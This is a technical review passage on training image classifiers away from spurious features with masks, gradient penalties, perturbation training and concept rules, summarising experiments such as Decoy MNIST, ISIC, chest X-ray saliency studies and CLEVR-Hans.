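Bishop established the connection for neural networks, with noise on the whole input, in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Wager, Wang and Liang derived the logistic formula above in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013). They pointed out that the formula does not depend on the label, and used unlabelled documents to estimate the penalty. In XIL, a mask on an unlabelled image could in principle help estimate the penalty in the same way.

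The small-noise penalty and the RRR loss respond to confidence in opposite ways. RRR multiplies the squared gradient by (1 − 2p)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so one factor rises exactly as the other falls. For a logit gradient of 2, the values are:

| Probability of the correct class | RRR penalty | Small-noise penalty, before multiplying by σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
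| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.953 | 3.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.004 |

This affects how training changes w₁, the relevant feature's weight. A model can reduce the RRR penalty by becoming less confident, which lowers both w₁ and w₂, whereas it can reduce the small-noise penalty by becoming more confident, which raises w₁. At the weights (1, 2) and the input (1, 1), the derivatives of the small-noise penalty are −0.164 for w₁ and only +0.017 for w₂. The prediction loss pushes w₂ up, and for the penalty to outweigh it, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is far too large for the approximation to hold.

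Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally accurate, but too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, it followed the exact penalty for most of training and became slightly less accurate as the predictions became highly confident. The formula also gives too low a value in the two-feature model. If the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, x₂ becomes 3 or −1, and the formula gives an extra loss of 0.36 when the exact value is 0.61. *Dropout* noise, which deletes features at random, is an example of a large change, and *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) finds that its exact penalty does not shrink with confidence.

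If the model's logit is curved, the expansion has one more term, (σ²/2)(p − y)z″, where z″ is the second derivative of the logit with respect to x₂. Bishop drops this term because it averages out at the optimum if the network is flexible enough and there is plenty of data. In the opening example the gradient is zero, so this is the only term left. It is about 0.85σ², or 0.000085 for a standard deviation of 0.01. Small random counterexamples therefore do little more than a gradient penalty to correct a model that depends on x₂ but has a zero gradient at the training point.

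Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study training on the most damaging change to the whole input within a small radius. For two-layer networks and a closely related objective, they prove that the effect also approaches a penalty on the input gradient as the radius shrinks. If every pixel may change by the same maximum amount, the penalty adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components instead of their squares.

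Before that limit is taken, their penalty is the most the output can change within the radius, divided by the radius. For the opening function at x₂ = 0, with x₂ kept between 0 and 1, the penalty is 1 for a radius of 1 and 0.03 for a radius of 0.01.

### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) cite this weakness as a reason to train on larger changes inside the mask. They argue that a gradient penalty controls the model at the training points, and that this control extends to other inputs only if the model is smooth. If the slope of f is zero at x₂ = 0 and can change by at most c per unit of x₂, then f can change by at most c/2 between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. For the opening function, c is 6, so the limit is 3, which rules out nothing. If c were 0.2, f could change by at most 0.1.

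Their first theorem states a version of this for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting smooth functions to data. Each input feature has a length scale, which sets how far the feature must move before the output can change much. The model has two features, the second of which is irrelevant, and its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every training point. When the irrelevant feature moves by δ, the theorem gives a lower bound on the change in the output, proportional to

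δ · α/β,

where α and β are the parameters of the prior distribution for the length scales. The ratio α/β is the expected value of 1 divided by the squared length scale. To make the bound small, the length scales must be long, and the same prior applies to both features. The function then has to be very smooth in the relevant feature too, and may fit it badly.

The usual way to smooth a deep network, a penalty on the weights, smooths it over all features, though in principle a developer could smooth only the irrelevant one. The proof uses an approximation for small δ, so the bound's dependence on α/β is more informative than its exact value. Heo and colleagues derive a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks, with the size of the weights in place of α/β.

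The second theorem concerns robust training, which keeps the loss low when the irrelevant feature changes. It limits the resulting change in the output to

2C · (α/β) · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ,

where δₘₐₓ is the largest change in the irrelevant feature and fₘₐₓ the largest output. C measures the gaps that training leaves. For any possible input, it is the greatest distance along the irrelevant feature to an input where the loss is low. If training covers only x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 for each value of x₁, an input with x₂ = 0.5 is half a unit from the nearest covered one, so C is 0.5. If it covers every value in between, C is zero and the output cannot change at all. Better coverage can therefore replace smoothing.

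The theorems do not quite prove that robust training is better. One gives a lower bound and the other an upper bound, and the upper bound assumes that training has achieved a certain coverage. But a small demonstration supports the argument. With a gradient penalty and no penalty on the weights, a network's decision boundary ran in the right direction at each training point but curved between points. Adding a strong weight penalty straightened it, while robust training produced a nearly straight boundary without one.

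### Three ways to perturb the masked region

The loss that Heo and colleagues propose is

L = L_pred(x) + α · max L_pred(x + ε·M),

where M is the mask and the maximum runs over all changes ε of at most κ per pixel. (This α is a weight for the second term and has nothing to do with the prior.) The label stays the same, so the altered input is a counterexample that the program chooses anew as the model changes. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, and the paper tests three substitutes.

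Random perturbation adds Gaussian noise inside the mask and averages the loss over several noisy copies of the input. It takes little compute but may miss the changes that affect the prediction.

Worst-case perturbation uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a harmful change. The program computes how the loss depends on each masked pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts back any change larger than κ. It repeats this seven times and trains on the result. In the two-feature model with κ = 2, the search would lower x₂ from 1 to −1, which was the more useful of the two copies in the earlier example. The search can miss the worst change. In the opening example, it would not move from the training point because the gradient there is zero. A random starting point would usually avoid this.

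Interval bounds provide a guarantee without the search. The program starts with the full range of values each masked pixel may take and computes each unit's lowest and highest possible values, layer by layer. It then combines the lowest possible logit for the correct class with the highest possible logits for the others, and trains the network on the loss computed from this combination. If the correct class still has the highest logit, no change to the masked pixels within that range can make the network misclassify the image.

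The bounds are loose, however. In the ReLU example above, when x₂ ranges from 0 to 1, the first term ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between −0.5 and 1.5. The true range is only 0 to 1, because both terms depend on the same x₂ and can't vary independently. The error accumulates with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend this method only for networks of fewer than four layers.

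### Many irrelevant features

Perturbation has a weakness of its own when the mask is large. In a proposition about linear regression, Heo and colleagues consider D irrelevant features that all equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are

1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

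With D = 100 and K = 10, the irrelevant features together keep 100/110, or 91%, of the weight; if there were only one, it would keep 9%. The share is larger with 100 features because their independent noise averages out. Their mean has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the relevant feature, so relying on the mean helps the model predict well.

Heo and colleagues present this as a drawback of perturbation compared with a gradient penalty, but it applies to a squared gradient penalty too. Wager and colleagues note that for linear regression, noise and a penalty on the squared weights are exactly equivalent, so a penalty of matching strength would leave the same 91%. The sum of squares stays small when a total weight of 1 is spread over 100 features. The remedy is stronger noise or a stronger penalty. Noise with a variance of 100 would reduce the share to 9%.

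An exact worst-case perturbation would avoid this problem, because shifting all 100 features by κ in the same direction changes the output by κ times their total weight, even if each feature's weight is small. The difficulty in worst-case training is finding such a change among so many pixels.

### The results of 2023

The main experiment used a harder version of Decoy MNIST. Half of each image shows the digit and the other half shows a simple colour pattern, and the two halves swap places at random. The pattern indicates the correct label in the training images but a wrong one in the validation and test images, so a network that used only the pattern would score zero on those.

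The other datasets in the table are the sugar-beet leaves, whose test images have an average colour as their background, and ISIC. Each cell gives the average accuracy and then the worst group's accuracy, in per cent. The groups are the classes for the first two datasets. For ISIC, they are cancerous lesions, benign lesions with a coloured patch and benign lesions without one.

| Training | Half-image decoy | Leaves | ISIC |
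|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Worst-case | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Worst-case + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
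| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

On the decoy images, the gradient penalty and worst-case perturbation (using interval bounds) each reached about 70% accuracy alone, and 96.9% together. The input gradients may explain why. With the gradient penalty alone, the median gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had suppressed both. With interval bounds alone, the gradient on the decoy was only 5% of the gradient on the digit, but its absolute size was 6.7. In networks trained with both methods, the decoy gradient was small both in absolute size and relative to the digit gradient.

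The size of the perturbation mattered as much as the derivation suggests. With worst-case training alone, a maximum change of κ = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 19.1%, hardly better than no correction. Accuracy rose to 62.5% at κ = 1 and 74.6% at κ = 2, then fell to 57.0% at κ = 5.

The gradient penalty's score is less certain. It scored 72.5% in the main comparison, but when Heo and colleagues varied λ separately, its best average accuracy was 64.1%, and every other value of λ gave between 39% and 50%. They also tuned the weight penalty, so they may have used a different one in the main comparison. Both scores are far below the combination's accuracy, which stayed above 95% for λ between 0.1 and 1.5.

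In a further test on the leaves, the researchers added noise of increasing strength to the background of the test images. With a standard deviation of about 1 in their notation, the gradient penalty alone reached 71.6%, and the penalty combined with worst-case perturbation reached 69.8%. At the strongest setting, 30, the penalty alone fell to 56.1%, about the same as the uncorrected network's 55.8%, while the combination still reached 67.5%. The penalty alone had made the network insensitive to small changes in the background but not to large ones.

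The gains on ISIC were smaller. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining the penalty with worst-case perturbation gave more even accuracies, 69.6% on the benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on the cancerous ones.

None of the perturbation methods completely removed the dependence on the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches on benign images with their average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after worst-case training, and from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with interval bounds. These figures varied by about 17 points between runs, too much to rank the two methods reliably, but both drops are large.

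For a pre-trained network, they used six classes from Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for relevant and spurious regions. They also measured relative core sensitivity, which compares how much noise in each region harms performance and is higher when the network relies more on the relevant one. It rose from 47.9 without correction to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with worst-case perturbation and 65.0 with both. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty alone and to 94.6% with both.

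The improvement requires longer training. On ISIC, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and training with worst-case perturbation took 4.9 times as long. Combining worst-case perturbation with the gradient penalty took 7.0 times as long.

### Why CDEP scored 14.5% here and 97.1% elsewhere

CDEP did no better than the uncorrected network on the half-image decoys, although it had reached 97.1% on Decoy MNIST in the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues. Heo and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the dataset. Every method does well on the original version, where the decoy covers 16 of the 784 pixels, so they made a harder one in which it covers half the image.

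The benchmark also used a small convolutional network, while this experiment used one with three fully connected layers. Before correction, the benchmark network scored 78.9% and this one 15.1%, so CDEP had much less to correct in the benchmark. CDEP achieved most of its benchmark gain even with arbitrary masks, and such a general smoothing effect may help against a small patch but not against half an image.

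The low score could also partly reflect the choice of λ. Heo and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000, whereas the benchmark used a million. Their correction may have been too weak, although the two implementations may scale the penalty differently. CDEP did help on the harder images when added to worst-case perturbation, raising accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. Similarly, a penalty on integrated gradients reached 26.7% on its own and 80.5% in combination.

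### Replies and successors in 2025 and 2026

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also object that the gradients of the prediction loss and the attribution penalty can partly cancel, which stalls training. They trained 30 networks per setting to distinguish drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. They then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, a check that needs no attribution map.

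With 50 training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 58.7% and those trained with the gradient penalty scored 61.6%. With 1,000 images, the scores were 84.6% and 82.2%. The paper's own method, which aligns features inside the network in a separate training step, scored 77.2% with 50 images and 91.6% with 1,000. The drawings had no planted confounder, so the results are better evidence about learning from little data than about removing a known wrong reason.

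The comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues did have planted confounders. Penalties and rewards on input gradients raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but hardly improved accuracy.

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 paper took a different route with Ghitu and colleagues in 2025. Their robust variant of RRR does not ask whether the prediction changes inside the mask. It penalises the largest masked gradient found anywhere within a certain distance of the training point:

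L = L_pred(x) + λ · max ‖M · ∇f(x + M·ξ)‖,

where the maximum runs over changes ξ smaller than a chosen size. For the opening function, a search up to 0.5 away from x₂ = 0 would find slopes of 1.5 at x₂ = 0.5 and −4.5 at x₂ = −0.5. The larger of these in size is 4.5, so the penalty would no longer be zero. If the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the region, moving a distance r within it changes the output by at most δr.

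The published proof gives a looser bound with an extra term. That proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivatives, which is not true in general. The simpler bound does not need this assumption.

The paper again approximates the maximum with random samples, a gradient search or interval bounds. As printed, these formulas measure how much the gradient differs from its value at the training point. For the two-feature model that difference is zero for any value of w₂, so the method also has to penalise the gradient itself.

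In the new comparison, adding interval bounds on the prediction to the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the original Decoy MNIST only from 92.2% to 93.1%. On the half-image version, the same addition had raised it by more than 24 points, to 96.9%. The bounds alone reached 89.7% on the original. The robust variant, which instead puts interval bounds on the gradient, reached 97.0%. On the leaves, it reached 82.7%, compared with 76.5% for the 2023 combination, and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 82.3%.

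Ghitu and colleagues also adapted the idea to text. They put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" in front of every negative one. In the test reviews, one of the two words appeared at random. The program chose replacements from known spurious words to make the gradient as large as possible. Accuracy was 50.0% without correction, 71.4% with the ordinary gradient penalty and 86.8% with this method.

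When they kept the weight penalty fixed, the accuracy of the earlier methods on Decoy MNIST hardly depended on how many training images had masks. When they moved the weight penalty away from its tuned value, accuracy fell quickly. They suggest that the weight penalty may have contributed more to earlier results than the attribution penalty did, or was at least indispensable. This agrees with the first theorem of 2023, and it means that when the weight penalty is tuned, the whole gain cannot be credited to the user's masks.

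The version with interval bounds on the gradient needed no weight penalty on this dataset and failed only when there were no masks. But adding or removing layers lowered its accuracy sharply, so a developer who changes the architecture would probably have to retune the method.

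## Do better attribution maps bring better accuracy on new data?

People who correct a model's explanations usually expect that moving its attributions to the region an expert would use will also make the model work better on data from elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started with this assumption but came to doubt it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Earlier researchers had inspected chest X-ray models that failed at new hospitals, found high attribution on the patient's shoulder, and concluded that the misplaced attribution explained the failure. If they were right, training that moves attribution back to the relevant anatomy should improve both the maps and the accuracy.

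### Activation matching and the other methods

In these experiments an outline marks the relevant region, so the mask covers everything outside it. Two of the methods, the RRR loss and GradMask, penalise input gradients inside the mask. The others use a masked copy of the image, with the pixels outside the outline shuffled. Shuffling destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values, and reshuffling each time prevents the network from learning a fixed artefact.

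Activation matching, which Viviano and colleagues introduced as ActDiff, penalises the difference between the network's internal responses to the two versions:

L = L_pred + λ‖o(x) − o(x̃)‖,

where x̃ is the masked copy and o(x) is the list of values in a late layer. The loss involves no attribution map. In the two-feature model, let the logit stand in for the late layer and let the copy replace x₂ = 1 with −1. The difference is 4 for the weights (1, 2) and 0 for (3, 0). Activation matching also catches the curved function 3x₂² − 2x₂³, which has a zero gradient at both training values, because replacing 1 with 0 changes the output by 1.

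An adversarial method has the same goal but uses a second network, which predicts from the late layer whether the image was masked. The classifier learns to make that prediction impossible. The last method is a control that trains the classifier only on masked copies and tests it on whole images. It has no penalty or λ and does not constrain how the network responds to the background of a whole image.

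Viviano and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, ten times per method. To score a map, they selected its highest-attribution pixels, as many as the outline contains, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the outline by the number in either. If the outline has 100 pixels and 60 of the selected ones fall inside it, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

### Crosses, where the assumption mostly held

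The first task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. The crosses could appear anywhere, but each of the 500 training images also had a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The validation and test images swapped these positions. A network that relied on the box would rank every test image the wrong way round and have an AUC of 0, as the uncorrected network did.

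All the methods stopped the network from relying on the box, though training with RRR and GradMask was unstable and never reached the best result. Across runs, networks with higher overlap tended to have a higher AUC.

The network trained on masked images was an exception. It generalised even though its average attribution map still highlighted the box, as the uncorrected network's did. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the outline also respond to similar features outside it.

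This can be harmless. Suppose a network adds 1 to its score for each cross and 0.8 for a box in either corner. Images with two crosses score 2.8 and images with one score 1.8, with the box supplying 29% of the first score and 44% of the second. The attribution is correct, but the ranking is perfect because the box adds the same amount to both classes. The box could still cause classification errors that don't affect the AUC. A threshold of 1.5 would separate masked images, which score 2 and 1, but would label every whole image "two crosses".

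### Chest X-rays, where it did not

The other two tasks used real X-rays. In the hospital task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from NIH. The outline was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the view task, the network had to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in testing 90% had been X-rayed from the other. The outlines were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease.

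Each overlap cell contains the scores for input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Occlusion blanks one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

| Training | AUC, hospital | Overlap, hospital | AUC, view | Overlap, view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
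| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

In the view task, activation matching raised AUC the most, even though its overlap fell on all three measures. GradMask had the highest overlap under input gradients but raised AUC only to chance level. In the hospital task, activation matching improved the maps most, but training on masked images gave a higher AUC while barely changing the maps.

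The hospital results are less clear than the view results. The gains in AUC are no larger than the variation between runs, but the six averages still tend to show higher AUC with higher overlap, as expected. Under integrated gradients, the correlation between the two is about 0.5, compared with about −0.1 in the view task. Six averages are too few to establish whether AUC and overlap are related, but Viviano and colleagues also plotted the individual runs and found no clear relation in either task.

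They repeated both tasks without the link between disease and hospital or view. The uncorrected networks reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.76, and no method improved on these by more than 0.01. GradMask still raised overlap in the hospital task, from 0.42 to 0.48 under integrated gradients. Activation matching lowered the AUCs to 0.63 and 0.60.

### How the settings affected the result

Viviano and colleagues chose λ using validation images that had the same reversed link as the test images, which someone with only confounded data cannot do. When they gave the validation images the same link as the training images and set λ to 1, every method scored below 0.5 in the view task. Activation matching fell to 0.33, below the uncorrected network's 0.37. In the hospital task, masked training (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still beat the uncorrected network (0.64). Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend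 validation images from a different source, which does not require knowing what the confounder is.

The RRR results in the table hardly test the penalty, because the search picked a λ of 0.0001 in both tasks, the lowest value it allowed. But RRR did not help with λ = 1 either.

For activation matching, a wider search in the view task selected a λ of less than a trillionth, and the network still reached an AUC of 0.71. Viviano and colleagues believe that even a tiny λ constrains the network strongly when the outlines are small. A simpler possibility is that much of the gain came from other settings, such as the learning rate, which was about 600 times lower than the uncorrected network's. Either way, a network with less overlap generalised better, so the maps were a poor guide to accuracy on new data.

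### Confounders that are not regions

A mask can move attribution from one place to another, but this doesn't help if the confounder is also inside the outlined area. In the view task, the average images of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network could recognise the view from the lungs alone.

Some confounders affect the whole image rather than one region. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every pixel slightly brighter. If an attribution penalty covers the background, the network can still use the brightness inside the lungs. Its attributions would then match the expert's outline, but it would still fail at the other hospital. Differences in scale or an overall colour cast can cause the same problem. A mask cannot single out such properties, but generated counterexamples can alter them.

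A missing object is another case. In the ISIC skin-lesion images, coloured patches occur only beside benign lesions, so the absence of a patch is evidence of cancer. An annotator therefore has no patch to mark in a photograph of a cancerous lesion.

People may also be unable to see the confounder. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even though it is not apparent to a human viewer. If sex correlates with the diagnosis, inspecting maps one at a time may not reveal the problem. They propose comparing attributions across regions automatically instead.

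Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well attribution maps reveal different kinds of confounder. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the confounder, they added it to images of other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch. The maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but did not reliably highlight the blur, even though it occupies a definite region.

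The maps also gave false positives. For input gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity between the map and the tag's true location was 0.65 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 in networks that did not. A user who saw a map from a network that did not rely on the tag might try to correct a problem the network did not have.

### Maps that misrepresent the model

False alarms like these are unfaithful explanations, which do not reflect what the model uses. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) studied models that answer questions about pictures and called a map plausible if it agreed with human marks. They argue that faithfulness determines whether a plausible map is informative. Across their models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14.

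They then examined 4 million individual predictions and measured the faithfulness of each attribution map by keeping or deleting the parts of the input with the highest attribution. Among the most faithful maps, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility made almost no difference to that chance.

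VisFIS adds four terms to the prediction loss. The alignment term rewards agreement between attributions and human marks, and the invariance term penalises attribution on irrelevant parts. The sufficiency term trains the model on copies that keep only the relevant parts, and the uncertainty term trains it to give equal probabilities when those parts are missing. The table gives results on computer-generated scenes. Accuracy is measured on questions whose usual answers differed from those in training, and plausibility is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

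| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Alignment only | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency only | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| All four terms | 43.8% | 22.7 |

The alignment result fits the original assumption, since accuracy and plausibility rose together. But the most accurate model had less plausible maps than the uncorrected one. The human marks mattered for VisFIS, since the full method scored only 33.3% with random marks. HINT, by contrast, had gained as much from random scores as from human ones.

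Ying and colleagues also asked whether tests of a model's reasons could help predict its accuracy on the changed questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed ones. Adding three measures of whether the model used the relevant parts of the input lowered the correlation to 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction.

### When the mask does separate the confounder

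Masks can still be useful. In the crosses task, the box was known, visible and separate from the crosses, and suppressing attribution outside the outline stopped the network from relying on the box. The agar in the sugar-beet images was a similar case.

Work on a network called ISNet gives an argument for using masks in this situation. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a loss that penalises the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to the background. LRP follows the influence of each unit on the next layer, so suppressing this relevance should also restrict the background's influence on the output. The argument applies only to background bias and would not cover a scanner's effect on the lungs.

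The choice of attribution method also matters. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, the original ISNet paper, reports that versions of LRP that ignore negative evidence did not produce resistance to background bias in preliminary tests. This makes sense with two classes, where evidence against one class is evidence for the other, so a penalty that ignores negative evidence still lets the network use the background as evidence against a class.

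### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test, by Dembinsky and colleagues, supports Viviano and colleagues. Object-only copies raised accuracy the most but improved the maps only modestly, whereas attribution penalties and rewards improved the maps more than they improved accuracy. The 2022 benchmark showed a similar pattern on skin lesions. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with input gradients, and the maps also improved under related explanation methods such as integrated gradients, but less reliably under occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

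An experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows how hard it can be to judge a correction. A coloured square matched the label in 95% of training images, and combining all four VisFIS terms raised accuracy on images with random squares. The network also did better with the object alone and worse with the square alone, and its maps shifted to the object. But the maps were less faithful when tested by deleting pixels in order of attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the correction changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. The uncorrected network's maps could be more faithful because they showed the square it was using.

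In a large study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether an attribution map can at least warn of a wrong prediction. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH images, then tested both on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each disease a network reported, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means that attribution is no more concentrated on the chest than it would be by chance.

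The attribution score barely separated correct reports from false ones. For the convolutional network, its AUC was 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks' own confidence gave AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69 across all sites and both networks. Adding the attribution score to a confidence-based detector fitted at NIH raised the AUC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

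In Hanoi, the addition made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among NIH reports with similar confidence, those with attribution more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi greater concentration was associated with correct reports. Chapagai and colleagues think a different mix of diseases explains much of this reversal. They also point out that a confident false alarm, like a correct report, rests on evidence inside the chest. Their networks had not been corrected and the chest is a very coarse region, so the study is stronger evidence against using maps as a safety check than against training with masks.

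Two other papers report better accuracy on new data after training on attributions. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) aligns attributions with regions that a trainable component selects, and tests the classifier on photograph collections it was not trained on. This method beat the others in most of these tests. For example, when trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the next best method. But the regions are learned during training rather than marked by an expert, and higher average accuracy does not show that the networks with the best maps generalise best.

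*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports strong results in most transfers between datasets. It suggests that the exceptions occur because attributions can be noisy in cluttered scenes, which weakens the guidance and occasionally strengthens a spurious correlation. It adds that consistent explanations may hurt performance when the features that determine a label differ between the old and new data.

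## Can the penalty act on concepts inside the network?

A penalty can act on a concept if some part of the network represents it. Researchers have represented concepts as a table of object properties, such as "large" or "grey", and as a direction in the network's activations, which are the values its units compute for an image. Both let a user object to a colour or a brightness shift, which a mask cannot separate from the relevant pixels. But a direction only estimates how the network encodes the concept, and that encoding can change if earlier layers keep training.

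### Rules about objects

Suppose a class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is grey in every training image. A network may learn to detect grey cubes. Its attribution map then highlights the cube, which is the right object, so the user has nothing to mark as wrong.

In 2021 Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, in *Right for the Right Concept*, created the CLEVR-Hans datasets to study this problem. The images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vary in position, shape, size, material and colour. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, each with 3,000 training images:

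- Class 1 has a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training.
- Class 2 has a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training.
- Class 3 has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no confounder.

The validation images contain the same confounders. In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded.

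The model has two parts. The first, Slot Attention, separates the image into objects and fills in a table with one row per object and one column per property. Stammer and colleagues used a version pretrained on labelled scenes. The second part, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients give each table entry an attribution, so an explanation can show that the prediction depended on "grey" in the cube's row.

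The user answers with a logical rule. For example, the rule that every image of class 1 contains a large cube is

isclass(img, 1) ⇒ ∃obj [in(obj, img) ∧ size(obj, large) ∧ shape(obj, cube)].

A program converts the rule into a grid of zeros and ones over the table. A rule can apply to one image, a whole class or the entire dataset, so a single rule can replace thousands of masks. The loss has one term for each part of the model:

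L_expl = λ Σᵢ r(Aᵢᵛ, êᵢʰ) + (1 − λ) Σᵢ r(Aᵢˢ, êᵢᵍ).

Aᵛ is an ordinary mask over the image and Aˢ is the grid over the table. The two ê terms are the corresponding explanations, and r measures the mismatch, for example with a squared difference or the RRR penalty. In this formula λ divides the weight between the two kinds of feedback. The experiments corrected only the table's explanations, on the assumption that the first part already recognised objects almost perfectly.

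For comparison, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and corrected its Grad-CAM maps with exact outlines of the relevant objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, none | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional, outlines | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
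| Object-based, none | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Object-based, rules | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the outlines moved the maps onto the right objects but left test accuracy almost unchanged. The rules raised accuracy by nearly ten points, but the simulated user supplied the complete, correct class rules, which is far more information than an objection to one colour.

A second experiment used only one such objection, that grey should never matter for any class, and enforced it with the RRR penalty. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to 83%. Results varied by several points between runs. The experiment therefore shows that the rule corrected its target, but not that it left the other classes unharmed.

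The method also requires a table with a column for the confounder. A model trained to name colours and materials, for example, has no column for a scanner's effect on an image.

### A direction for an artefact

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) do not require named properties. They are based on the idea that adding a concept to an image shifts a given layer's activations in roughly the same direction each time. To estimate that direction, a developer only needs to know which images contain the concept, not where it appears.

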